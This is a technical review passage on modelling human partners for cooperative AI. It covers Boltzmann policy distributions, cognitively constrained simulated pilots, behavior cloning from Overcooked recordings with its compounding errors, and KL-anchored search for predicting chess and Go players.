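Suppose the commuter has one of three habits, one for each route, and takes the habitual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The habits have the same starting probabilities as before, 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The model at first predicts A with a probability of about 0.13. This rises to 0.59 after one day on A and 0.87 after two. After four days it is about 0.90, which is the upper limit because even someone with the A habit takes another route 10% of the time.

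The general version is the Boltzmann policy distribution:

p(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π. (Applied strictly to the three habits, this would start them at 0.11, 0.62 and 0.27, because each habit's return includes its stray days. The prediction after four days on A is still 0.90.) To predict an action, the model averages over policies, giving more weight to those that fit what the person has done so far:

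p(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) p(π | s_1, a_1, …, s_(t−1), a_(t−1)) dπ

Computing J(π) requires a reward, so the designer must know what the person is trying to do or learn it from other data. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that fitting a very flexible reward to recordings amounts to imitation learning and loses the advantage of needing little data.

The person must also be fairly close to optimal. If route A had a return of −8 instead of 1, the A habit would start out about 500 million times less likely than the B habit. Each day on A multiplies the relative odds of the A habit by 18, so the commuter would have to take A for seven days in a row before that habit became the more likely one under the model. A beginner who plays a whole three-minute game badly, in a different way each time, would finish the game before such a model adapted.

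### How to compute a distribution over policies

A policy for Overcooked assigns six probabilities to each of an enormous number of states, so no computer can store a probability for every policy. Laidlaw and Dragan instead trained one neural network that can represent many policies. It takes the current state and a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, and outputs action probabilities. Each new draw of z, held fixed for a game, gives a different but consistent player. For Overcooked they used 1,000 numbers, after finding that agents trained with a 100-number version collaborated less well.

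Training has to make the network's policies match the Boltzmann policy distribution. Minimising the KL divergence between the two comes down to maximising

E[ β J(π) ] + H(q)

where q is the distribution over policies that the network produces. The first term asks for policies that earn a high return, and PPO can improve it in the usual way. The second asks for variety. This entropy is over whole policies, so a single player who acts at random does not supply it. The network needs players who differ from one another.

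Nobody can calculate H(q) directly, so the method estimates it with a second network, the discriminator:

1. Define a base distribution of policies that ignore the reward. At each state, independently, draw a set of action probabilities that usually favours one or two actions strongly.
2. Show the discriminator ten state-action pairs from one policy at a time, and train it to give high scores to the network's policies and low scores to base policies.
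3. Use its average score on the network's policies, which at the optimum equals the KL divergence from the base distribution. The entropy is a constant minus this divergence.
4. Train the policy network to maximise E[ β J(π) − d(π) ], where d(π) is the discriminator's score, and keep retraining the discriminator as the policies change.

The policy network is thus trained to produce policies that earn reward and are hard to distinguish from arbitrary ones. Ten pairs was a compromise, because using more made the discriminator's task too easy and training unstable.

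Predicting a person's next action requires inferring which values of z fit their behaviour so far. Laidlaw and Dragan first approximated this inference directly, treating the numbers in z as independent, but this was slow and restrictive. For a better method that avoids inferring z, they sampled 50,000 policies and played one game with each. They then trained a transformer, the type of sequence model behind most language models, to predict each action from everything earlier in the game. Training on so many simulated players teaches the transformer to adjust its predictions to a new player's habits.

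The first test used a grid where a simulated person walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. The simulated people varied in how often they took their usual side, from 50% to 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted their movements better than Boltzmann rationality at every level of consistency, and did especially well with the most consistent walkers. It predicted better even at 50%, where the walker chose a side at random, because the walker never turned back halfway and Boltzmann rationality still assigned some probability to turning back.

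### Predicting real cooks

The main test used recordings of pairs of people that Carroll and colleagues had collected in three Overcooked kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each step, each model was given the game so far and predicted one player's next action. Self-play and Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance in all three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a behavior-cloned model trained on other people's recordings from the same kitchen, even though the policy distribution's only human data came from the current player's game, which lasted about three minutes.

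Laidlaw and Dragan give examples of states that a player reached several times in one game, making the same suboptimal move each time. Boltzmann rationality kept predicting the better move, while the policy distribution switched to predicting the move the player preferred.

But more than half of people's recorded actions in Overcooked are "stay", so a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this by building a version with no reward, which started from arbitrary policies and adapted to the player. It scored about as well as the clone and the full policy distribution, but did badly when they left out the "stay" actions.

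Leaving out those actions also improved Boltzmann rationality's results. Part of its poor performance in the headline result therefore came from failing to predict pauses, because people stop to think but an efficient planner has little reason to stand still. On the remaining actions, the policy distribution still outperformed Boltzmann rationality and was still slightly less accurate than the clone.

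The other comparisons support the idea that people are consistent. Predictions got worse when Laidlaw and Dragan changed the base distribution to model individual players as more random. They also tried training a network from scratch to imitate the player during the game. This used the same human data as the policy distribution but generally predicted less well, so knowing the reward helped.

### Training an assistant with the policy distribution

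Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents with each human model as the partner and scored the agents with a human proxy. For the Boltzmann policy distribution, they drew a new partner from the distribution at the start of every game.

Agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners tended to do poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and approached the performance of agents trained with a clone, though they fell short in Forced Coordination. This is a good result for a method that uses no human recordings, especially as the proxy was again a clone, which probably favours clone-trained agents. No people played with any of the agents.

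Some of the agents had a memory of what their partner had done, so they could in principle adapt to that partner's way of playing. They did about as well as agents that saw only the current state and couldn't adapt, which counts somewhat against the explanation in terms of habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are just harder to train. The benefit may instead have come from practising with a great many different partners, which they compare to an infinite population. If so, the policy distribution helps by providing variety, and its ability to learn an individual's habits, which clearly improves prediction, has not yet made the agents better assistants.

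### Letting β vary

A simpler way to make the Boltzmann model more realistic is to stop treating β as a constant. Researchers often set it by rule of thumb, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting it too high is especially harmful when a program learns what someone wants, because the program then treats mistakes as deliberate choices.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) has a robot estimate β as it watches a person walk. The estimate stays high while the person moves as predicted. If they swerve around an obstacle that isn't on the robot's map, the estimate falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot keeps its distance. Estimating β made little difference compared with two fixed values when the robot's model of the person was right, but it gave safer and more efficient paths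 when the model lacked the person's goal or an obstacle they were avoiding. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) also lets the person's goal and β change along the way.

The robot can infer from a falling β that its predictions are poor, but not what the person will do instead. That is enough for staying out of someone's way, but an assistant working with the commuter would wrongly conclude that they are unpredictable.

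People may also be careful in some situations and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), so a trajectory's weight becomes exp( Σ_t β(s_t) R(s_t) ). The model can then represent a cook who is nearly optimal at an open counter and erratic in a crowded corner.

Because β(s) and R(s) appear only as a product, nobody can tell from one person's behaviour whether that person is clumsy in the corner or just doesn't mind what happens there. Lerner addresses this by fitting several people at once and assuming that they share a reward but differ in skill. The evidence so far is thin. In a small grid world, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly, but Lerner did not run the planned tests on Overcooked recordings. The product form also makes this a Boltzmann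 model with a reweighted reward, so once β(s) is fixed, past actions again have no effect on the prediction.

A related method, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), estimates how skilled each demonstrator is, either overall or state by state. The state-by-state version improved results in only one of four experiments, where the task involved several skills and the simulated demonstrators were good at different ones.

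Other researchers change the planner instead of the noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes simulated people short-sighted by lowering their discount factor, over-optimistic by distorting their beliefs about what will happen next, and averse to losses by altering their reward. A short-sighted planner makes the same mistake every time it reaches the same state, so its errors are systematic, unlike Boltzmann noise. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user who plans sensibly but forgets, and has the assistant estimate how fast the user's memory fades as the user navigates a simple maze. To build such models, someone has to guess the right weakness in advance.

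### Simulated pilots with noise or delay

In shared control, a person and a program steer the same vehicle. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a marked site. The copilot isn't given the site's location. It receives the pilot's commands as an extra input and has to learn what they indicate about the location. It then takes the action closest to the pilot's command among those it estimates to be good enough.

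Reddy and colleagues tested it with three simulated pilots. The first two began as a program trained to play well with the site in view, which they then impaired:

- The noisy pilot takes a wrong action 30% of the time, like someone who hits the wrong key.
- The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, like someone with slow reactions. At 50 steps a second, this holds an action for about an eighth of a second on average.
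- The sensor pilot only fires the side thruster that pushes towards the site. It ignores gravity and never uses the main engine.

The assumption of independent mistakes holds for the noisy pilot but not for the laggy pilot, whose last action strongly predicts its next one even when the lander's state is known.

| Pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
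| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The copilot flying alone landed at the site only 3% of the time, compared with 72% for the unimpaired pilot. The copilot prevented most of the crashes but recovered only a small part of the skill lost to impairment.

Reddy and colleagues also trained copilots with one pilot and tested them with another. The laggy pilot landed 31% of the time with a copilot trained with it, 38% with one trained with the noisy pilot, and 29% with one trained with no pilot. With 100 flights each, those differences could easily be chance. The sensor pilot landed 46% of the time with its own copilot, 10% with the noisy pilot's, and never with the laggy pilot's. (Its 46% here, against 6% in the table, suggests that the training settings differed between the two experiments.) Copilots performed about as well whether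 a good pilot's errors came from noise or from delay, but copilots trained with those pilots could not help one that used the controls for a different purpose.

Twelve human participants each flew 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot, and every one landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less with the copilot. This is weak evidence about the simulated pilots, however, because that copilot had not trained with any of them. It had first trained without a pilot and then adjusted to each participant's flights. Reddy and colleagues had also strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people.

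*AvE* (2020) later reused the same pilots as a first test of its copilot, which was trained to keep the lander easy to control. The copilot outperformed the baseline with every pilot except the laggy one, where the two performed equally well.

### Partners who react late and miss small changes

The laggy pilot learned to fly with perfect reactions and was given a delay only afterwards, so it never learned to compensate in the way that a person who has always had slow reactions learns to brake early. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) therefore impose cognitive limits before training, so that each simulated partner learns to play as well as it can within them.

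The simulated partners' limits come from laboratory studies of people. A partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After starting an action, it must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting the next. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. A change in speed usually has to exceed 7 to 11% of the last speed it noticed, with a minimum threshold for slow movement. Each of the 45 partners has its own limits within these ranges, and the delays vary randomly during play.

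To test whether the constraints made the partners play more like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play Lunar Lander alone and compared their play with that of the constrained partners and 45 ordinary trained agents. They measured 22 features of play, such as how long a player holds a key, and combined them into a distance between groups. The distance from the human group was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for the ordinary agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, and 95% of these distances fell between 0.57 and 3.03. The constrained partners therefore played more like people than the ordinary agents did, but were still easy to distinguish from people.

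The limits made the partners fly more like people in some ways but not others, so slow reactions evidently account for only part of how people fly. The lengths of the constrained partners' side-thruster presses overlapped with people's by 73%, while the ordinary agents' didn't overlap at all. People held the main engine on for 562 milliseconds at a time, the constrained partners for 353 and the ordinary agents for 98. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained partners took only 131, slightly less than the ordinary agents' 146. The constrained partners also used the thrusters too much and differed from one another far less than people do in how long they held the main engine.

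Simmons and colleagues then split the controls, giving the side thrusters to a simulated partner and the main engine to the agent being trained. The agent trained with constrained partners did about as well as agents from population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play when paired with kinds of partner that neither agent in the comparison had trained with. Its score rose from 203 to 267 when it moved from its own kind of partner to the others, while the other two agents' scores fell by 35 and 48 points. Simmons and colleagues point out that this comparison favours it, because the constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with.

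All of these partners were simulated. Simmons and colleagues planned a study in which 100 people would fly with each type of agent, but had not yet run it when they wrote the paper.

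## Behavior cloning from recorded play

Unlike noisy and cognitively limited planners, which start from a reward and add human weaknesses, behavior cloning builds a simulated person from recordings of people and needs no theory of why they play as they do. But the simulated person depends on a small number of recorded games and on how researchers prepare the data. Carroll and colleagues made most of these choices for Overcooked in 2019, and papers from 2026 still follow many of them.

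### The Overcooked recipe

Carroll and colleagues had people play each kitchen in pairs for about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. They discarded games that ended early or had very low scores. A soup is worth 20 points, so each score cut-off amounts to a minimum number of soups.

| Kitchen | Discarded if the score was below | Soups needed to stay in | Games left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 11 | 16 |
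| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 14 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 8 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 8 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 9 | 15 |

They describe the cut-offs as roughly what one person could score alone, although nobody can deliver a soup alone in Forced Coordination. Filtering removes the weakest players, so an assistant that trains with the clone gets little practice with beginners, who probably need the most help. The filter is also imprecise because it uses the pair's joint score, so it can keep a beginner who had a strong partner and remove a good player whose partner wandered off.

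The researchers then randomly split the remaining games in half, one half for the training model and the other for the proxy, and separated each game into two single-player recordings. In a typical kitchen, each model had eight games, played by at most 16 people. Setting aside 15% of the data to check the fit left about 16,000 actions for training, or about 12,000 in Forced Coordination.

A single model is trained on all the players in one half of the data. Its expected cross-entropy is lowest when the probability it gives each action equals the share of recorded players who took that action in that situation. Suppose half of these players always carry onions clockwise round the Coordination Ring and the other half always go anticlockwise. The best-fitting clone leaves the onion dispenser in each direction with probability 0.5 and chooses again on every trip, which none of the recorded players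 did. Remembering the clone's last direction also doesn't help an assistant trained with it predict the next one.

The network receives 64 features that Carroll and colleagues wrote by hand, rather than the full state of the kitchen. Most are the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook and of the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving counter and pot in each stage of cooking. The features also include the player's own location, which way they are facing, and whether there are empty counters beside them. Relative positions let the network apply what it learned in one part of the kitchen to another, which matters with so little data. But the features cover only the nearest object of each kind, so the clone can't respond to a second dish further away. They also leave out everything that happened earlier in the game.

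These features are the input to a network with two layers of 64 units and about 8,700 weights. The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning used a larger type of network that received the complete state, so the simulated person and the assistant receive different descriptions of the same kitchen.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule did not otherwise change the clones' behaviour. Applied literally, though, it also interrupts ordinary pauses. People stand still on more than half of their timesteps, and a cook waiting for soup may stand still for much longer than three. Laidlaw and Dragan dropped this rule but kept the features, the network and the held-out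 proxy.

Carroll and colleagues trained five copies of each model from different random starting weights, then picked a training model and a slightly stronger proxy by hand. The difference in skill between the two therefore reflects the researchers' choice and doesn't measure how far people outperform their clones. Laidlaw and Dragan also selected partly on score, by stopping each clone's training when it played best with itself.

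Laidlaw and Dragan also had to edit the recordings, because the game had changed since 2019 and cooks now had to press a button to start cooking the soup. They inserted button presses where players would have needed them, so their clones were trained on a few actions that no player took.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a clone has a 2% chance at each step of taking an action that the person it imitates would not have taken. In a 400-step game, it would take eight such actions on average, and its chance of taking none would be 0.98^400, or about 0.03%.

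Eight slips do harm mainly because the clone may not recover from each one as a person would. A slip can lead to a situation that isn't in the recordings, such as a plate left where no recorded player left one. The network still outputs probabilities there, but it extrapolates them from other situations, so they are more likely to be wrong. The clone then makes more slips, and the game moves further from anything the recorded players did, a problem known as compounding error.

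Knott and colleagues tested clones in situations with an obvious right answer. The best clones passed 21% of the tests of unusual states, compared with 86% for the hand-written planner. They passed 45% of the tests of coping with different partners, and 29% of the partner tests that also required memory.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage compounding can do. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and C is the expected total cost, then

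C(clone) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of T. The clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected loss is the sum over t of this probability times the steps lost, which is at most T²ε and can't exceed T.

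With a slip rate of one in 10,000, this sum is about 8 steps for a 400-step game and about 31 for an 800-step game. It roughly quadruples because doubling the length gives the clone twice as many chances to slip, and each slip can affect about twice as many later steps. With a slip rate of 2% and 400 steps, T²ε is 3,200, which is not a useful limit because the game has only 400 steps. The sum is 351, so a clone that never recovered would be lost for about 88% of the game on average.

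Clones often do recover, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) gave a bound for that case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that one wrong action would lower the score by at most u if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. The clone then scores at most uTε less than the demonstrator, a gap that grows only in proportion to the length of the game. In Overcooked, u is usually small, since a good cook can undo a wrong step in a second or two. But ε in this bound is the error rate in the situations the clone reaches, whereas researchers normally measure the error rate on recorded play. Knott and colleagues' results suggest that the rate in the situations the clone reaches could be much higher.

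Some later theory is more favourable to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed clones that minimise cross-entropy and use the same network at every step, as the Overcooked clones do. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the upper limit on the reward a clone loses relative to the demonstrator grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and demonstrator, measured as a share of the possible reward.

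These results probably apply only loosely to models cloned from people. The demonstrators in both experiments were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the main theorems assume that the network could represent the demonstrator exactly. A network without memory can't represent someone whose next move depends on what happened a minute ago. People also vary their actions, and Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for such demonstrators. They found linear growth again only under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

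### How a trained assistant makes it worse

A clone can encounter situations missing from its training data because of its partner as well as its own mistakes. The recordings show people playing with people, and an assistant plays differently. Yang and colleagues found that people wait on about 55% of steps, while an agent trained by self-play never waits. A clone paired with such an agent has a partner unlike any in its data, even before either makes a mistake.

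Training the assistant adds to this distribution shift, the difference between the situations met in training and in use. Reinforcement learning tries many actions and favours those that raise the score with the clone. Suppose that when the assistant blocks a corridor, the clone puts its onion on a convenient counter, though a person would wait for the corridor to clear. If this raises the score, the assistant will learn to block the corridor. No human pair played this way, so the recordings contain nothing to correct the clone. Carroll et al. and Yang et al. both warn that reinforcement learning will exploit such errors.

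The standard remedy for compounding error is to collect data in the situations the clone reaches. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from Ross and colleagues, runs the current clone, records those situations, asks the demonstrator what to do in each, and retrains on all the data so far. This works well when the demonstrator is an expert or a program that can supply the right action, but it is less suited to imitating ordinary people. Someone looking at a paused kitchen scene can say where they would go next, but probably not whether they would have hesitated for two steps first.

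Carroll and colleagues suggested a version in which people simply play:

1. Train a clone on the recordings so far.
2. Train an assistant with the clone.
3. Record people playing with that assistant.
4. Add the new recordings to the old ones and repeat.

If the assistant has learned to block corridors, the new recordings will show how people respond, and the next clone can learn from that. They will also show people adjusting to an unusual partner, which is rare in games between two people. Sixteen three-minute games take 48 minutes, so a round for one kitchen doesn't take long. But each new assistant may find a different weakness in the new clone, and the number of rounds needed can't be known in advance. People playing normally also won't reach all the odd situations that the clone reaches through its own mistakes. Carroll and colleagues left this repeated recording and retraining for future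 work.

Collecting more data by querying the demonstrator doesn't always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that methods that can do this, including DAgger, do no better than ordinary behavior cloning in the worst case, which involves situations from which even the demonstrator could not recover. Most mistakes in Overcooked are recoverable, so this result gives little reason to avoid collecting new data there.

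Generative adversarial imitation learning instead lets the simulated person practise. A policy plays the game and earns reward when a second network can't distinguish its play from the recordings, so it gets practice in the situations that its own mistakes produce. Carroll and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but behavior cloning gave better human models.

### Giving the clone a memory

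A clone with memory can avoid blending everyone into one average player. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, predicts the next action from the whole game so far. If the recordings contain several types of player, the best prediction averages over the types, giving more weight to those that fit the game so far. The Boltzmann policy distribution treats policies in a similar way. Training the network to lower its cross-entropy teaches it to approximate this average, without anyone having to label the players or decide how many types there are.

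Suppose that half the cooks in the Coordination Ring prefer to go clockwise and half anticlockwise, and that each goes their preferred way on 90% of trips. A clone without memory predicts a clockwise trip with probability 0.5 every time. With memory, the ideal prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 0.82 after one clockwise trip, and reaches 0.89 after two.

Memory also changes how the clone behaves as a training partner. Its first trip is still random, but that trip becomes part of its history and makes the next one likely to go the same way. The clone therefore behaves like one particular cook throughout a game and may behave like another in the next, so the assistant can now benefit from detecting its partner's habits. A clone with memory can also represent differences in skill, because a slow start makes slow play later more likely.

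Laidlaw and colleagues found that a recurrent clone predicted people's actions in their Minecraft task better than one that used only the current state. They note that using past states departs from the formal definition of the assistance game, in which the human policy depends only on the current state and the goal. They also suggest that a single recurrent model can capture differences in people's skill. However, memory did not eliminate compounding error, and their clones still built more slowly than the people they imitated.

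A clone can represent only the types of player that appear in its data. Eight games from a filtered set may show only a few habits, none of them typical of beginners. A clone with memory may also face a new kind of unfamiliar situation, because after a mistake its history differs from every recorded player's, even if the kitchen looks normal.

Researchers can also choose the style of play directly. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) uses short first-person descriptions to steer imitation towards different kinds of behaviour. In one Cramped Room game, the closest matching description at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 was the same one, about grabbing onions quickly and caring more about speed than precision. The simulated cook therefore kept a recognisable style, but this example doesn't show how closely it resembled any particular person.

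### Starting from a near-optimal player

A clone usually starts with random weights, so it has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people differ from good cooks. Yang and colleagues argue that this wastes human data, since self-play can teach an agent to cook without any. Their method, the Optimal Behavior Prior, copies the weights of an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens, then trains them further on human recordings by ordinary behavior cloning.

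The starting weights act as a Bayesian prior on how people behave. Random weights correspond to expecting people to act at random, while copied weights correspond to expecting good play, which training on the recordings then corrects. In a second version, Yang and colleagues froze every layer except the last. This assumes that people and near-optimal agents can share an internal representation of the kitchen and differ only in how they act on it.

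They tested the method on a harder problem than the 2019 recipe had to solve. Their clones had to work in any of about 10^13 small kitchens. Hand-written features that suited all of these kitchens would have been very difficult to design, so the networks received the full state, encoded as 910 numbers.

The recordings came from a simulated person, so Yang and colleagues could compare each clone with the exact policy it was supposed to imitate. The simulated person chose the next task greedily, planned a route to it, and waited with probability 0.5 at each step. They recorded it playing one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, which gave about 32,000 single-player steps. They then tested the clones in five other kitchens, ranging from easy to hard.

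The ordinary clones earned no reward in any of the five kitchens. They began some of the right tasks but got stuck before delivering a soup. Clones initialized from the self-play agent earned rewards much closer to the simulated person's, and freezing their early layers helped further, especially in the harder kitchens.

Cross-entropy differed little despite this difference, averaging 1.60 for the ordinary clone, 1.70 for the clone that started from self-play, and 1.61 for the version with frozen layers. The ordinary clone's cross-entropy was low mainly because it gave too much probability to waiting. On the steps where the simulated person waited, its cross-entropy was even lower than that of the simulated person's own policy.

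A model needs little skill to get a score like this. It could ignore the kitchen and always give waiting a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five actions 0.1. If the player waits half the time, the model's cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.30, or about 1.50. That is slightly better than all three clones, even though the model would choose its actions at random.

Yang and colleagues conclude that similarity in reward may be a better measure of a human model than cross-entropy, but that it is still unreliable because a model could match people's scores without playing like them. The two measures also conflicted when the team designed its simulated people. A version tuned to match real players' scores waited on only 4% of steps and had a cross-entropy of 3.19 on real play, compared with 1.62 for the version used in the main experiments.

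The better clones were also better training partners, though sometimes only slightly. Every agent in that comparison started from self-play weights, so the advantage came from the clones. Agents trained with the better clones tended to stay out of their partner's way, while self-play agents often forced the partner to change course.

The choice of simulated person probably favoured the method. Apart from choosing tasks greedily and pausing at random, it played like an efficient planner, so a clone that started near-optimal had little left to learn except when to wait. Yang and colleagues reply that their simulated person scored far below the optimum, and that two other versions, which made mistakes in movement and choice of task, gave similar results in preliminary tests. However, those mistakes were Boltzmann noise, which doesn't reproduce the consistent habits of real people. The study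 shows that starting from a good player can greatly reduce the data needed when people play like slow planners. It included no real people, so how well they fit that description is still an open question.

### What papers from 2026 still use

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used the 2019 recordings and trained two clones per kitchen, each with two layers of 64 units. They changed the split, giving about 70% of the games to one clone and 30% to the other. The clone trained on the smaller share served only as a test partner. It learned from just three games in Forced Coordination and five in each of the other kitchens.

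Their own agents trained with a population of self-play partners, so the held-out clone in their study served only as a human proxy. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise tests its agents both with proxies learned from human demonstrations and with real people.

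## Imitation policies improved by KL-anchored search

Clones predict people fairly well but often play worse than the people they imitate, while planners play well but not the way people do. Both problems appear in chess and Go. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate chess players of different strengths. The Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of points below them, on a scale that runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. In Go, the paper reports that KataGo, a program trained by self-play, chose the move a professional had played only 35 to 43% of the time, depending on the size of its network, compared with 58% for an imitation network.

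Clones of weak players can be stronger than the players themselves. The weakest Maia network seems to play better than the people it imitates when it always chooses its most probable move, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. Clones fall short of stronger players because those players look further ahead than a network that chooses moves without search.

KL-anchored search, or piKL, starts from a clone and lets a planner change the clone's choices, but penalizes every change. The clone is then called the anchor policy and written τ, which from here on no longer stands for a trajectory.

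### The objective and its solution

For a single decision, let Q(a) be the expected return after action a. The planner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the anchor, and λ sets its price. To find the best π, write out the KL divergence, which turns the objective into

Σ_a π(a) [ Q(a) + λ log τ(a) − λ log π(a) ]

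Now define a candidate policy, with Z as the total that makes its probabilities add up to one:

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z

Taking logarithms shows that Q(a) + λ log τ(a) equals λ log π*(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and the anchored planner chooses each action with probability

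π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ )

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, and people choose them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so they choose the worst action most often.

| λ | Probabilities of the three actions | Average reward | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
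| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.11 |

One extra unit of reward multiplies an action's odds by exp(1/λ), which is 1.3 when λ is 4 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. When λ is 1, the best action is only slightly more likely than the one people usually take, but when λ is 0.25, what people usually do has very little effect on the planner's choice.

If the anchor is uniform, τ(a) is the same for every action and cancels out, leaving π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ), which is Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1/λ. In the example, a uniform anchor and a λ of 1 would give the actions probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. People usually take the first action, but the Boltzmann model predicts that they rarely will, because it contains no information about how often they take each action.

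The same kind of penalty is common outside games. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) notes that training language models on human feedback relies on such a penalty to keep the model close to a trusted reference policy.

### How tree search comes to be anchored

In a real game, the value of an action depends on everything that follows, so the planner has to estimate Q by looking ahead. Monte Carlo tree search does this by running many short simulations from the current position. In each position it passes through, a simulation takes the action with the highest value of

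Q(a) + c_puct · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in that position, N is the total for all actions, and c_puct is a constant the programmer sets. The second term favours actions that are likely under τ and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, a network estimates the outcome, and the search updates the average Q of every action along the path. When the search ends, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to n(a).

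Nothing in this procedure mentions a KL divergence. However, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits approximate the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ_N KL(τ ‖ π)

where λ_N is close to c_puct/√N once N is large compared with the number of actions. If τ is a clone of people, ordinary tree search is already a form of anchored search, and c_puct sets the strength of the anchor. A very large c_puct reproduces the clone, and a c_puct near zero picks whatever has the highest Q. The anchor also weakens as the search gets longer, since four times as many simulations halve λ_N. A programmer who gives the search more time without raising c_puct will get a stronger but less human player.

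The KL divergence here is the other way round, KL(τ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ τ), so the solution is different too:

π(a) = λ_N τ(a) / ( α − Q(a) )

α is larger than every Q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-action example with λ at 0.25, this formula gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.05 and 0.87. The action people usually take gets 0.09, compared with 0.002 under the exponential formula, because KL(τ ‖ π) becomes very large when π gives too little probability to an action people often take, whereas KL(π ‖ τ) becomes very large when π gives too much to an action people hardly ever take. Jacob and colleagues used both versions in different games and did not find the choice critical.

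### Predicting chess and Go players

Jacob and colleagues ran tree search with three of the Maia chess networks, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. The search used 50 simulations per move, so a c_puct of 2 corresponds to a λ of about 0.29 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

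The table shows the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly, and how often it beat the same network without search. The chess figures are for Maia1900, the strongest Maia network, predicting players of the rating it was trained on.

| c_puct | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: wins against the clone | Go: moves predicted | Go: wins against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
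| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

With c_puct at 2, the program predicted people better than the clone did and won 88% of its games against it. Weakening the anchor further made the program stronger but its predictions worse. The improvement in prediction is small, at 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but well above the standard error of about 0.1.

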